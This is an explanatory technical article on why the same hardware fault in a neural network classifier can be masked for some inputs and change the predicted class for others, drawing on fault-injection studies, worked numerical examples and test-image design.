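# Why the same hardware fault can be masked for one input and change the classification for another

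## Hardware faults in neural network classifiers

A neural network classifier is a program that sorts inputs, most often images, into a fixed list of classes, such as the ten handwritten digits. A defect or disturbance in the circuits it runs on can change its results. In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) replaced one stored number in the first layer of LeNet-5, a small network that recognises digits, with a very large one. The network then classified an image of a "0" as a "7". With the same damage, the network may still classify a different image correctly.

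Engineers who study hardware failures distinguish faults from errors. A fault is a physical defect or disturbance in the hardware, such as a flipped memory bit or a wire that always carries a 1. An error is a value in the computation that, because of a fault, differs from what working hardware would have produced. A chip can have a fault for a long time without producing any error.

### How a classifier computes its answer

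The network consists of layers of small computing units, the neurons. A neuron takes in numbers from the layer before it, the activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products together with one further number, the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. For a single neuron, the formula that Sze, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks*, give comes to

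y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x are the incoming activations, the w the weights, b the bias and f the activation function. A very common choice for f is ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Take a neuron with weights 4 and −5 and a bias of 1. If the activations are 3 and 2, the sum is 12 − 10 + 1 = 3, and ReLU passes on the 3. If another image produces activations of 1 and 2, the sum is 4 − 10 + 1 = −5, and the neuron passes on 0. The weights and the bias are the same for every image, and only the activations change.

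Sze and colleagues distinguish training, which determines the network's weights and biases, from inference, which runs the trained network on new inputs. A deployed classifier normally does only inference.

Image classifiers usually begin with convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position of the image to detect local features such as edges. Pooling layers may follow, and these often keep only the largest value from each small patch. Fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives all the activations of the previous layer, commonly come last. The final layer outputs one score per class, and the classifier chooses the class with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so an image that scores 9.1 for cat and 4.0 for dog is classified the same way as one that scores 5.2 for cat and 5.1 for dog.

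All these numbers are stored as bits, and the damage from one wrong bit depends on its position. In an 8-bit integer, the number 5 is 00000101. Flipping the last bit gives 4, while flipping the bit that stands for 64 gives 69. Many networks use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have a sign bit, eight exponent bits that set the scale and 23 bits for the digits. A flip in a high exponent bit can multiply a weight by a very large power of two.

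### The parts of an accelerator

An accelerator is a chip, or part of a chip, whose circuits specialise in neural network arithmetic. Its core is an array of units that each multiply an activation by a weight and add the product to a running sum. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of one widespread design, the systolic array. In this version, the weights stay in place on the grid while activations move through it from left to right and partial sums from top to bottom. The activations and weights have 8 bits, but the sums build up in 32-bit registers, which are small stores inside the circuit. An accumulator under each column adds the bias, and further blocks round the sum back to 8 bits, apply the activation function and do any pooling the layer needs. Buffers, which are memories on the chip, hold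 the weights, activations and biases and fill from a larger main memory outside it. An instruction buffer holds the list of operations, a controller steps through it, address generators work out which memory cells to read or write, and a direct memory access unit copies blocks of data between main memory and the buffers.

The buffers for weights and activations, the multipliers and the adders are data structures, which hold or compute the numbers. Instructions, address generators and schedulers are control structures, which determine what operation runs, on which data and in what order. A fault in a control structure can make the chip fetch the wrong data or stop altogether. Graphics processors (GPUs), which run a large share of neural networks, also have data structures, such as registers and arithmetic units, and control structures, such as schedulers.

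### How long a fault lasts

Chips that run neural networks outside data centres, such as those in cars or cameras, often work at low voltage to save power and have little room for protective circuitry. *RAPID-DNN* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2026) lists radiation, voltage fluctuations, timing errors, heat and ageing among the natural causes of faults in such chips. Meta (2024) also lists manufacturing defects as a cause. Attackers can cause similar bit errors on purpose, for instance with Rowhammer, which flips memory bits by disturbing neighbouring cells. The cause often determines how long a fault lasts. The slides *ML Accelerator Reliability* (Deutsch, Ulitzsch and colleagues, 2025) link particle strikes to transient faults and increased electrical resistance to intermittent faults, which come and go. They link permanent faults to electromigration, the slow displacement of metal atoms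 by the current in a wire.

The shortest-lived fault is a bit flip in the middle of a calculation, as when a particle flips one bit of a running sum without damaging the circuit. Sotiropoulos, Neu and colleagues (2026), in *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger for Belle II*, model such an upset as a bit that keeps its wrong value until the circuit next writes to the same place, which happens quickly in a busy register. The wrong sum may still spread through the rest of the run, because one activation feeds many neurons in the next layer, but the next image's activations overwrite the old ones.

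A bit flip in a stored weight lasts longer than one in a temporary value because chips typically load the weights once, when the application starts, and afterwards only read them. After the flip, the chip uses the wrong weight for every image until the correct one is reloaded from a clean copy. In their experiments, Geissler and colleagues therefore kept each set of wrong weights in place for 1,000 images in a row, but drew a new fault for every image when they flipped bits in temporary values.

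A stuck-at fault permanently holds one bit or wire at 0 or 1, regardless of the correct value. In *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) specify such a fault in a weight by the layer, the connection between neurons, the bit position and the value at which the bit sticks. They also argue that bit flips in stored weights should be treated as permanent faults, because the weights are read-only during operation and the flips accumulate. A stuck-at fault can also occur in a multiplier, an adder or a register, where it acts on whatever numbers pass through. *On the Resilience of RTL NN Accelerators* (2018) distinguishes permanent faults, which are present in every clock cycle of the computation, from transient faults, which are present in a single cycle.

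Wrong stored weights and stuck-at faults persist from one input to the next, so the same fault can affect many inputs in ordinary use. A passing bit flip affects one image, and the next image runs on a healthy chip. A second image would be affected by the same flip only by a remarkable coincidence or in a simulation that repeats the flip at the same place and moment. If a camera has a stuck bit in one adder, however, all of the thousands of pictures it takes go through that adder. Classifying one picture correctly does not show that the camera will classify the others correctly.

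### Fault injection

Natural faults are rare and hard to trace, so researchers cause or simulate them deliberately, a method called fault injection. Ruospo and colleagues use a typical procedure for permanent faults. They run the undamaged network on a set of test images and save its results, the fault-free output (often called the golden output). Then they inject one fault, run all the images again, compare each result with the saved one, and remove the fault before injecting the next. Jonckers and colleagues study temporary bit flips, so for each image they do one fault-free run and then many runs with a flip in a randomly chosen register at a randomly chosen moment. This measures how dangerous a flip in each register is on average. To learn which images a particular fault harms, researchers have to keep the fault fixed and change the image, as Ruospo and colleagues do.

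Researchers have to sample hardware faults because there are too many to test. The largest layer of Ruospo and colleagues' digit classifier has 3,211,264 weights of 32 bits each, and every bit could stick at 0 or at 1, for a total of 205,520,896 possible faults. At 47 milliseconds per image, testing them all on the 37 test images would take one machine about eleven years. The team drew 9,604 of these faults at random, enough to estimate the share of harmful ones to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. They kept the set of images small so that they could test that many faults, and the one-point margin accounts for the choice of faults but not the choice of images.

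Researchers can inject a fault at several levels, from the program down to the physical chip. The easiest way is to use software to change a weight or an activation while the network runs on an ordinary computer. This is fast and needs no knowledge of the chip, but because it alters only the network's numbers, it cannot inject faults into an address generator or a scheduler. Guerrero-Balaguera, Galasso and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment of Neural Networks in GPUs*, work at a lower level by inserting code after selected GPU instructions, so that every result passing through a register simulated as broken has the same bit stuck.

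Simulating the circuit itself gives access to every signal, including control signals. Engineers usually do this at the register transfer level, which describes the chip as registers and the logic between them, but these simulations are slow. Sotiropoulos and colleagues examined a chip that filters collision data in the Belle II particle physics experiment. A separate run for a fault in each of its 211,245 signals would have taken about 488 days, even with many runs in parallel. Emulation is faster. Engineers copy the accelerator onto an FPGA, a chip whose wiring they can reconfigure, and inject faults as the copy runs. The platform in *Late Breaking Result* (2025) processes 217 images per second through ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, while the software simulator in the same comparison processes 5.8 per second for only two of the layers.

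The most realistic test exposes the physical chip to a beam of neutrons or other particles. Jonckers and colleagues point out that the experimenter can observe few signals inside the chip and so learns little about how a fault spreads. The experimenter also cannot aim the beam at the same bit in the same clock cycle for a second image, so this test is poorly suited to comparing inputs under the same transient fault. The right method also depends on how far a design has progressed. In *Reliability Assessment of Deep Neural Networks and Accelerators Across Design Stages*, Ahmadilivani, Cherezova and colleagues (2026) recommend abstract models for early estimates, and circuit simulation or emulation when accuracy matters most.

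### What can happen to a run

When one image has gone through a faulty network, there are four possible outcomes. The output may be identical to the fault-free output. The scores may differ while the class stays the same. The class may change. Or the run may stall or crash and return no result. Research groups draw the lines in slightly different places and use different names:

| Outcome | Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues | Jonckers and colleagues | Ruospo and colleagues |
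|---|---|---|---|
| Same output | masked | no difference | masked |
| Other scores, same class | SDC-safe | non-critical | safe, or unsafe if the top score moves by more than 5% |
| Other class | SDC-critical | critical | unsafe |
| Stall or crash | DUE | no category | no category |

Silent data corruption (SDC) is a wrong result produced without warning. Deutsch and colleagues give the example of a chip that computes 1 + 1 = 3 and continues running. These errors are a nuisance in data centres, and Zheng, Wang and colleagues report in *SDCs in the Wild* that engineers who train large language models often cannot tell them from software problems. Sotiropoulos and colleagues divide detected unrecoverable errors (DUEs) into deadlocks, in which the chip or a part of it stops making progress, and timeouts, in which a run exceeds its expected time without finishing. Geissler and colleagues count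 a run as a detected error when a value overflows to infinity or becomes "not a number", since software can check for both and halt.

In the table, a fault is "masked" if the output is identical to the fault-free output. In a wider sense, a fault is masked on a given input if the predicted class is the same as without the fault, even if the scores differ, because a user who receives only the class name cannot see the difference. The wider sense can be assumed when a source does not require identical scores.

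In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues count a silent data corruption whenever the top class differs from that of the fault-free run, whether or not that class was correct. A fault that turns a wrong classification into a right one therefore counts as harmful. Geissler and colleagues avoid this by counting only images that the fault-free network classifies correctly, but this leaves out the difficult images that it already misclassifies.

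Each of these outcomes describes one run on one image. A stuck-at fault tested on a thousand images has a thousand outcomes, and a single percentage does not show which images the fault affected.

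## What it means for a fault to depend on the input

A fault is input-dependent if it is masked for some inputs and changes the predicted class for others. Even a network small enough to calculate by hand can have such a fault.

### One flipped bit and five inputs

Take a classifier that receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and chooses between two classes, A and B. It has one neuron for each class:

score A = ReLU(3x₁ + x₂ − 8)

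score B = ReLU(−2x₁ + 4x₂ + 5)

Then one bit of the stored weight 3 flips, changing it from 011 in binary to 111, or 7. From then on, the chip calculates score A as ReLU(7x₁ + x₂ − 8) for every input, while score B stays correct.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Fault-free scores A / B | Class | Scores with the fault A / B | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | 0 / 17 | B | 0 / 17 | B |
| (1, 0) | 0 / 3 | B | 0 / 3 | B |
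| (3, 4) | 5 / 15 | B | 17 / 15 | A |
| (2, 6) | 4 / 25 | B | 12 / 25 | B |
| (4, 1) | 5 / 1 | A | 21 / 1 | A |

Only (3, 4) changes class, and each of the other inputs keeps its class for a different reason. For (0, 3), the wrong weight multiplies a zero. Since 7 × 0 equals 3 × 0, the fault causes no error in the computation. For (1, 0), the product is wrong, and the sum is −1 instead of −5. ReLU turns both sums into 0, so the error doesn't reach the score.

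For (2, 6), the sum is positive, so the error passes through ReLU. Score A rises from 4 to 12, but B still wins with 25. For (4, 1), score A rises by 16, the largest error, but A was already ahead, so the error only widens its lead. For (3, 4), score A rises by 12 when B leads by only 10, so the classification changes.

The wrong weight adds 4x₁ to the sum for A, so the input determines the size of the error as well as what happens to it afterwards. As long as score B is above zero, the undamaged network chooses A when 5x₁ − 3x₂ is more than 13, and the damaged one chooses A when 9x₁ − 3x₂ is more than 13. The fault therefore changes the class exactly when 5x₁ − 3x₂ is below 13 and 9x₁ − 3x₂ is above it. The input (3, 4) meets this condition, with values of 3 and 15. On a graph of x₁ against x₂, the inputs that change class fill a wedge between two straight lines.

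### The table of faults and inputs

Other faults in the same network harm other inputs. One flipped bit could also change the weight 1 in score A to 3. Another could change the bias of −8. Signed 8-bit integers normally use a format in which the first bit stands for −128, so the chip stores −8 as 11111000, and flipping the first bit changes the bias to 120. A defect in the circuits that read out the result might also swap the two scores. The next table shows the outcome of each fault alone, with 1 where the predicted class differs from the fault-free one and 0 where it is the same.

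| Fault | (0, 3) | (1, 0) | (3, 4) | (2, 6) | (4, 1) | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 becomes 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Weight 3 becomes 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Bias −8 becomes 120 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| Scores swapped | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Vulnerability | 50% | 50% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 50% |

The flip rate of a fault is the share of inputs whose class it changes, which is the share of ones in its row. The vulnerability of an input is the share of faults that change its class, or the share of ones in its column. If d(f, x) is the entry for fault f and input x, and the table has F faults and N inputs, then

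flip rate of f = (1/N) Σₓ d(f, x)

vulnerability of x = (1/F) Σ_f d(f, x)

The average flip rate over all faults always equals the average vulnerability over all inputs, because both are the sum of every entry in the table divided by F × N. Here both are 50%. A run that stalls has no class to compare, so it needs its own mark. Counting stalls as harmful gives higher flip rates than leaving them out.

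A fault with a flip rate of 0% is masked for every input tested, one with a flip rate of 100% harms every input tested, and one with any rate in between is input-dependent. If no fault were input-dependent, each fault's row would be all zeros or all ones, so all the columns would be identical and every input would have the same vulnerability. Unequal vulnerabilities therefore mean that at least one fault depends on the input. Input-dependent faults can also produce equal vulnerabilities, for example when two faults each harm a different one of two inputs.

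In *DEAR-CNN*, Bellarmino, Bosio and colleagues (2025) filled in tables of this kind for real image classifiers. For each network, they drew about 16,640 faults at random, each a change to one bit of one weight, and ran all 10,000 test images under every fault. For ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, 2.46% of the runs were critical inferences, meaning that the fault changed the predicted class. This figure is an average over the whole table, and it would be the same whether every fault changed the class of 2.46% of the images or 2.46% of the faults changed the class of every image.

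The team found 826 critical faults, meaning faults that changed the classification of at least one image. These were about 5% of the total. Every 1 in the table is in one of these 826 rows, so a critical fault changed the classification of about half of the images on average. Individual faults may be far from this average.

Bellarmino and colleagues classify each fault by its worst effect on any image, so a fault that changes the classification of one photograph in 10,000 counts as critical, just like a fault that changes nearly all of them. Testing more images can therefore raise the number of critical faults but never lower it, whereas the estimated flip rate of a fault can rise or fall, and it stabilizes as the sample grows.

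### A network that always gives the same answer

With the bias at 120, score A is at least 120 for any input without negative numbers, and the network answers A whenever both numbers lie between 0 and 38. The fault is masked for (4, 1), because the fault-free answer there is also A, but it changes the answer for any input in that range whose fault-free answer is not A. The fault is therefore input-dependent by the definition.

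Suppose a fault makes a digit classifier answer "3" for every image. If the undamaged network assigns a tenth of the images to each digit, the fault changes the answer for 90% of them, which is a flip rate of 90%. A fault that made the network choose digits at random would also have a flip rate of about 90%. The flip rate reaches 100% only if the faulty network never gives the fault-free answer, so a lower rate is not evidence that some inputs still get a useful answer. Examining the predictions would reveal the constant-answer fault, because it is masked only for images that the undamaged network also classifies as "3".

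*Terminal Brain Damage* (2019) tested single-bit flips in the parameters of 19 networks, which stored them as 32-bit floating-point numbers. About half of the parameters had at least one bit whose flip could cut the network's accuracy by more than a tenth. In the five networks where the paper compared flips in both directions, only those from 0 to 1 caused drops this large. Such a flip in the exponent can make a weight enormous, and the resulting extreme activation overrides all the others.

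The same researchers also looked for flips with a very low flip rate. They chose one image and searched for single flips that would make the network assign it to a particular wrong class while reducing its overall accuracy by less than 5%. In a small digit classifier with 21,840 parameters, 141 such flips let an attacker change the classification of a chosen image from class 4 to class 6. Someone who tested one of these flips on a handful of other images would probably conclude that it was harmless.

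### Comparing with the fault-free output or the true label

If the input (3, 4) really belongs to class A, the flipped weight changes the predicted class and, in doing so, corrects a mistake.

How often this happens is clear from *Edge AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a study of LeNet with 8-bit integers. The researchers flipped single bits in the images, weights, biases and intermediate results, and ran all 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, for a total of nearly 825 million faulty runs. They distinguished five outcomes:

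| Answer without the fault | Answer with the fault | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 97.95% |
| Wrong | The same wrong class | 1.90% |
| Wrong | A different wrong class | 0.01% |
| Right | Wrong | 0.10% |
| Wrong | Right | 0.04% |

In these results, the fault changed the class in 0.15% of the runs and turned a right answer into a wrong one in 0.10%. Accuracy fell by only 0.06 percentage points, from 98.05% to 97.99%, because corrected answers offset about 40% of the new mistakes. All three figures are correct measures of the harm, but a reader who compares the 0.15% from one study with the 0.06% from another will see a difference that comes only from the choice of measure.

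The two references can disagree only on images that the undamaged network misclassifies. This digit classifier misclassifies about 2% of images, but the LeNet that Bellarmino and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 misclassifies more than 20%, so the choice of reference could matter much more there.

Some studies compare the faulty output with both the fault-free output and the true label. *HarDNN* (Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues, 2020) first defines a mismatch as a difference from the error-free run and then as a difference from the dataset label. *Fault Injectors for TensorFlow* (2020) measures accuracy against the true labels in some experiments and against the fault-free predictions in others. The fault-free output is the better reference for deciding whether a fault is input-dependent, because it separates changes caused by the fault from mistakes the network would have made anyway. It also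 needs no labels, which are not available for images from a camera on the road.

### When two transient faults are the same

A stuck bit can be identified by its location and the value at which it sticks, but identifying a transient fault also requires the time it occurs. If the weight 3 turns into 7 after the chip has calculated score A, the current input gets the correct answer and the chip uses the wrong weight only for later inputs. Convolutional layers use the same weight many times for one image, so, as *Edge AI Trustworthiness* points out, the early calculations can use the correct value and the later ones the wrong value. Most published experiments avoid this complication by flipping the bit before its first use.

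Timing matters even more in an accelerator's registers, which hold a different partial sum each clock cycle. Flipping the same bit of the same register one cycle later corrupts a different number, so each combination of register, bit and clock cycle needs its own row in the table. An experiment that draws a new random bit flip for every image leaves each row with at most a few entries, too few to estimate a flip rate.

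### No change in 10,000 images

The table can only include inputs that someone has tested. The fault that turns the weight 1 into 3 is masked for all five inputs above, but it changes the classification of (3, 1) from B to A. The undamaged network scores that input 2 for A and 3 for B, and the fault raises the score for A to 4.

Statistics can put an upper limit on how often such untested inputs occur. If a fault has a flip rate of p, the probability that it changes no classification among n independently drawn inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a higher flip rate would have produced at least one change with more than 95% probability. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering et al., 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who report a series of more than 30 operations without complications.

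If a fault changes the classification of none of 10,000 images, the upper limit on its flip rate is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. The true rate may be zero, but the test cannot show that. At 0.03%, a camera that classifies 30 pictures per second would still get a changed answer about once every two minutes. The limit is about 8% for a test with 37 images, and a test with five inputs rules out only flip rates above 45%. *Edge AI Trustworthiness* lists experiments on handwritten digits with 26, 37, 52 and 370 images.

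The rule also assumes that the test images are a random sample of the images the network will process in use, so a test on 10,000 daylight photographs puts no limit on the flip rate at night. The 95% applies to each fault separately. If thousands of faults each had a true flip rate of 0.03%, about 5% of them would still change no classifications in a test with 10,000 images.

### What varies from input to input in ordinary programs

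The same hardware fault can also have different effects for different inputs in other kinds of software. Li and Pattabiraman (2018), in *Modeling Input-Dependent Error Propagation in Programs*, ran nine programs, including simulations of quantum computers and of molecules, on ten inputs each. They flipped single bits in the results of instructions and counted a silent data corruption whenever the output differed from that of the fault-free run. The probability that an error corrupts the output for a given input corresponds to the vulnerability of an input to a classifier. This probability differed between the least and the most vulnerable input by a factor of 1.54 in a graph search program and by a factor of 42 in Lulesh, a simulation of flowing material.

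Li and Pattabiraman attribute the variation to two sources, which they separate with a formula:

P = Σᵢ Pᵢ × (Nᵢ / N)

Here Pᵢ is the probability that an error in the result of instruction i corrupts the output, and Nᵢ/N is instruction i's share of all executed instructions. Suppose a program has only two instructions, an addition whose errors corrupt the output 10% of the time and a comparison whose errors do so 50% of the time. If an input makes the program run nine additions for every comparison, P is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 50% = 14%. An input that makes it run equal numbers of both raises P to 30%, although each Pᵢ stays the same.

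An instruction's sensitivity to faults can also change with the input. In one of Li and Pattabiraman's examples, a program checks whether the 32-bit number 16 is greater than 512. Flipping any one of 23 bits makes the answer wrong, so a random flip has about a 72% chance of doing so. If another input lowers the limit to 64, the number of such bits rises to 26 and the probability to about 81%. In another example, a fault ends a loop in its second iteration, so an input that needs four iterations loses two and one that needs eight loses six.

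Earlier models counted only how often each instruction runs and treated its sensitivity as constant. The spread they predicted differed from the measured one by a factor of 7.65 on average. However, for 93% of the executed instructions, sensitivity varied by less than 10% between inputs. Because each sensitivity is an average over 100 random flips, it can stay the same even when different flips are harmful for different inputs. Li and Pattabiraman excluded faults in memory and control logic, which they assumed were protected separately.

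In the follow-up study *Peppa-X*, Rahman, Shamji and colleagues (2021) ran seven scientific programs on 30 random inputs each and ranked the instructions of each program by sensitivity. The rankings for different inputs were similar, with average correlations between 0.59 and 0.96 depending on the program, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Instructions that are fragile for one input therefore tend to be fragile for others, but the share of errors that corrupt the output can still vary widely. In Xsbench, a nuclear physics program, 1.17% of errors corrupted the output with the usual reference input and at most 5.50% with the random ones. The team then used the rankings to search for a worse input and found one for which 37.9% of errors corrupted the output.

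A classifier of the kind described in the previous section performs the same multiplications and additions in the same order for every image, so its loops always run for the same number of rounds and Nᵢ/N is constant. Only the sensitivity of each operation can vary, because the values change with the input. The five inputs of the small network, for example, all go through the same operations. Designs that skip multiplications by zero or stop early on easy images are exceptions, because their number of operations depends on the input. The factor of 42 should not be applied to classifiers, because in Li and Pattabiraman's programs 90% of the loops changed length with the input, while differences in the values alone affected the sensitivity of only about 7% of the instructions.

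Even with a fixed sequence of operations, inputs can differ greatly in how vulnerable they are to faults. In *Adaptive Soft Error Protection for Neural Network Processing*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024) flipped random bits in the images and layers of AlexNet, an image classifier, and YOLO, a network that locates objects in pictures. They measured the loss of accuracy separately for each input and found that it was close to zero for some, while others were extremely sensitive. The spread generally grew with the number of flipped bits. Unless these differences came entirely from the random choice of bits, some of the faults must be input-dependent, because faults that harmed every input or none would have made all inputs equally vulnerable.

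## When a faulty circuit still gives the right value

A fault can change a classification only if it makes some value in the computation wrong, and a faulty circuit does not do this for every input. Suppose the lowest bit of a multiplier's product is stuck at 1. The correct product of 6 × 3 is 18, or 10010 in binary, but the stuck bit turns the final 0 into a 1, so the multiplier returns 19. The correct product of 5 × 3 is 15, or 01111, which already ends in 1, so the multiplier returns the right answer.

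Engineers say that an input "activates" or "excites" a fault when it makes the faulty circuit return a different value than a working circuit would. Saying that the input "triggers" the fault avoids confusion with activations, the values that neurons pass on.

The same rule holds for any bit of the product except the sign bit. If the bit that stands for 2ᵏ sticks at 1, the product is too high by 2ᵏ when the correct bit is 0 and right when it is 1. If the bit sticks at 0, the product is too low by 2ᵏ when the correct bit is 1. The input determines whether the error occurs, but not its size.

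A flipped bit in a stored weight works differently. The weight is wrong for every input, and the error in each product is

error = (wrong weight − correct weight) × activation

The next table compares the stuck product bit with the flip from the small network above, which turned the weight 3 into 7.

| Activation | Correct product (weight 3) | Lowest product bit stuck at 1 | Weight 3 flipped to 7 |
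|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 15 | 15 | 35 |
| 6 | 18 | 19 | 42 |

An activation of 0 triggers the stuck bit but removes the error from the flipped weight. Small activations also keep the error from a wrong weight small. In the digit classifier examined in *On the Resilience of RTL NN Accelerators*, 84.5% of the values in the input registers lay between 0 and 0.1. This is one reason wrong weights did less damage there than wrong intermediate results, which go into the next addition without first being multiplied by a small activation.

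If a bit in a weight's memory cell is stuck at its correct value, the fault has no effect for any image. Otherwise, it acts like a flipped bit for every image. In a memory cell that holds activations, the correct bit changes from image to image, and so does the effect of the fault.

### Fixed weights and the mapping of operations

A multiplier receives an activation and a weight, and only the activation depends on the image. Suppose the lowest bit of the product is stuck at 1. With a weight of 3, the product is wrong for even activations and right for odd ones. With a weight of 4, every correct product is even, so the faulty result is always wrong. If the bit were stuck at 0 instead, the product with a weight of 4 would always be right. The same defect can therefore be harmless in one network and produce wrong products for every image in another.

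A fault on a wire inside a multiplier can affect even fewer inputs. Binary long multiplication multiplies each bit of the activation by each bit of the weight, and a separate wire carries each result. Suppose the wire for the activation's 4-bit and the weight's 2-bit, which adds 8 to the product when it carries 1, is stuck at 0. Then an activation of 5 times a weight of 3 gives 7 instead of 15, because 5 has a 4-bit and 3 has a 2-bit. With an activation of 3, the product is still 9, because 3 has no 4-bit. If the weight is 5, which has no 2-bit, the wire should carry 0 for every image, so the fault never changes the product.

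An accelerator usually has far fewer multipliers than the network has weights, so it loads the weights in blocks, and each multiplier uses many weights in turn. In *Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays*, Peltekis, Nicopoulos and Dimitrakopoulos (2025) measured how many more faults this exposes. They simulated an 8 × 8 array and, after loading each block of weights, fed it the same four short test inputs, made of numbers such as 1, −1 and 4. The weights of the first layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier, exposed 88.7% of all possible stuck-at faults. By the seventh layer, the share had levelled off at about 94.2%.

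Peltekis and colleagues attribute most of the remaining faults to paths inside the multipliers that the constant weights never trigger. They conclude that an array that passes the test will almost certainly compute correctly with its current weights. The coverage figure doesn't justify so strong a conclusion, because real activations take thousands of values, and a fault deep in a multiplier may affect the result only for a combination of bits that the test numbers do not produce. The team plans to add random test inputs to reach more paths.

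A fault's position determines how many operations it can affect. Ait Alama, Sakpal and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Strategies for Sustainable Reuse of Neural Network Accelerators with Permanent Faults*, simulated faults at three positions in a systolic array that keeps its weights in place. A stuck bit in a weight register affects only the products of one unit. A stuck bit on a link that passes activations to the right affects every unit further along that row. A stuck bit on a link that passes partial sums down a column distorts the sum accumulated so far, which includes more products the lower the link is.

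### Stuck at 1 and stuck at 0

*On the Resilience of RTL NN Accelerators* reports that bits stuck at 1 caused more wrong classifications than bits stuck at 0. The registers contained about 6.5 times as many 0 bits as 1 bits, so a randomly chosen bit was 0 about 87% of the time. Sticking it at 1 would therefore make the stored number wrong in about 87% of cases, while sticking it at 0 would do so in only 13%.

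Most bits are 0 because most values in a network are small, and the upper bits of a small positive number are 0. If the bit for 64 in an 8-bit integer sticks at 1, for example, a 5 becomes 69. If it sticks at 0, the fault has no effect until an image produces a value of at least 64. A stuck-at-0 fault in a high bit can therefore have no effect on most images but cause a large error in the few that produce a large enough value.

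In 32-bit floating-point numbers, the highest exponent bit is 1 only for numbers with a magnitude of 2 or more. If this bit sticks at 1, the number 3 is unaffected, 0 becomes 2, and 0.5 becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Ait Alama and colleagues found that stuck-at-1 faults in this bit could sharply reduce accuracy, while stuck-at-0 faults in the exponent usually raised the error rate by less than 1% of its original value.

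One explanation for the mild effect of stuck-at-0 faults is that networks normalise their values, which leaves the highest exponent bits at 0. This is true of the top bit, but the one below it is 1 for an ordinary value such as 0.5. Clearing that second bit divides the number by 2⁶⁴, which makes it practically 0. The resulting error is no larger than the original number, whereas a bit stuck at 1 can produce an error of almost any size.

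The activation function can also make a fault impossible to trigger. After ReLU, no activation is negative, so the sign bit is always 0. A link that carries these activations still transmits the right values if its sign bit is stuck at 0.

### Images built to expose faults

If the weights are fixed, choosing the image is the only way to control what a multiplier computes. *Image Test Libraries for the on-line self-test of functional units in GPUs* (Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues, 2023) uses this in a three-step method for designing images that trigger as many stuck-at faults as possible. The team, which included NVIDIA engineers, worked with the layout of a small 128-core NVIDIA GPU.

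First, the researchers work out which core multiplies which pixel by which weight. This depends on the chip and on the software that divides up the work, which they modified so that every core used every weight in the first layer at least once. They warn that dividing the work differently could change how faults spread. A software update could therefore change which images a defect affects, even if the chip and the network stay the same.

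Second, a program for automatic test pattern generation takes the multiplier's circuit diagram and searches for inputs for which a given stuck wire would change the output. Normally it can choose both numbers in a multiplication, but here it has to use the network's own weights and can choose only the pixel value. For ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, this step produced 128 pairs of a pixel value and a weight.

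Third, an algorithm places each pixel value at a position in an image where the intended core will multiply it by the intended weight. If all suitable positions are full, it starts a new image. The 128 values for each core fitted into six images, which look like coloured noise.

The multiplier has 12,510 possible stuck-at faults. In a simulation of its circuit, the six designed images exposed 94.74% of them on average across the cores. Six ordinary photographs exposed about 85%, as did six images of random pixels, and six checkerboard patterns exposed about 81%. More than 1,200 faults that the photographs did not expose can therefore be triggered by other images. With the selected weights, no pixel value could expose 3.89% of the faults, but later layers use other weights and may still trigger them. The multiplier was an open-source design, so the percentages may differ for NVIDIA's own circuits.

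To check the result, the researchers divided each faulty product by its weight. This gives the pixel value that would make a working multiplier produce the same wrong product, so they could imitate a broken circuit by running altered images through ordinary software. For the multiplier they checked, every fault that the circuit simulation had detected also changed the output of the network's first layer.

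### An exposed fault does not always change the class

The first layer's output can differ by as little as one wrong digit far after the decimal point, and the many later operations may remove that difference. The 95% is therefore the share of faults that the images trigger, not the share that would change a classification.

Porsia, Perlo and colleagues (2025), in *Image Test Libraries for the in-field test of ultra-low-power devices*, moved the check to the predicted class. They studied a small chip with a RISC-V processor, an open design, on which a single multiplier does all the multiplications for an 8-bit version of LeNet-5. They drew about 550 of the multiplier's 3,216 possible stuck-at faults and simulated each one with five images:

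| Image | Share of faults that changed the predicted class |
|---|---|
| Near-tie image with fault-exposing patterns | 96.01% |
| Ordinary handwritten digit | 94.93% |
| Near-tie image from the dataset | 94.74% |
| Random pixels | 93.84% |
| Image filled with fault-exposing patterns | 90.40% |

The image filled with number patterns chosen to trigger faults did worst. Porsia and colleagues explain that many of the errors it causes in the first layer are too small to affect the scores much, and that repeating a few patterns makes the multiplier repeat the same few calculations. For the most successful image, they kept 21 such patterns in place and adjusted all the other pixels until the ten digits had almost equal scores, so that even a small error could change the classification. That image exposed about six more faults than an ordinary digit did.

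The table also puts limits on how many of these faults depend on the input. The best and worst images differ by 5.6 percentage points, or about 31 faults, so at least that many changed the class of one image but not the other. The faults masked for each image add up to about 30% of the sample, so even if no fault was masked for more than one image, at least about 70% changed the class of all five.

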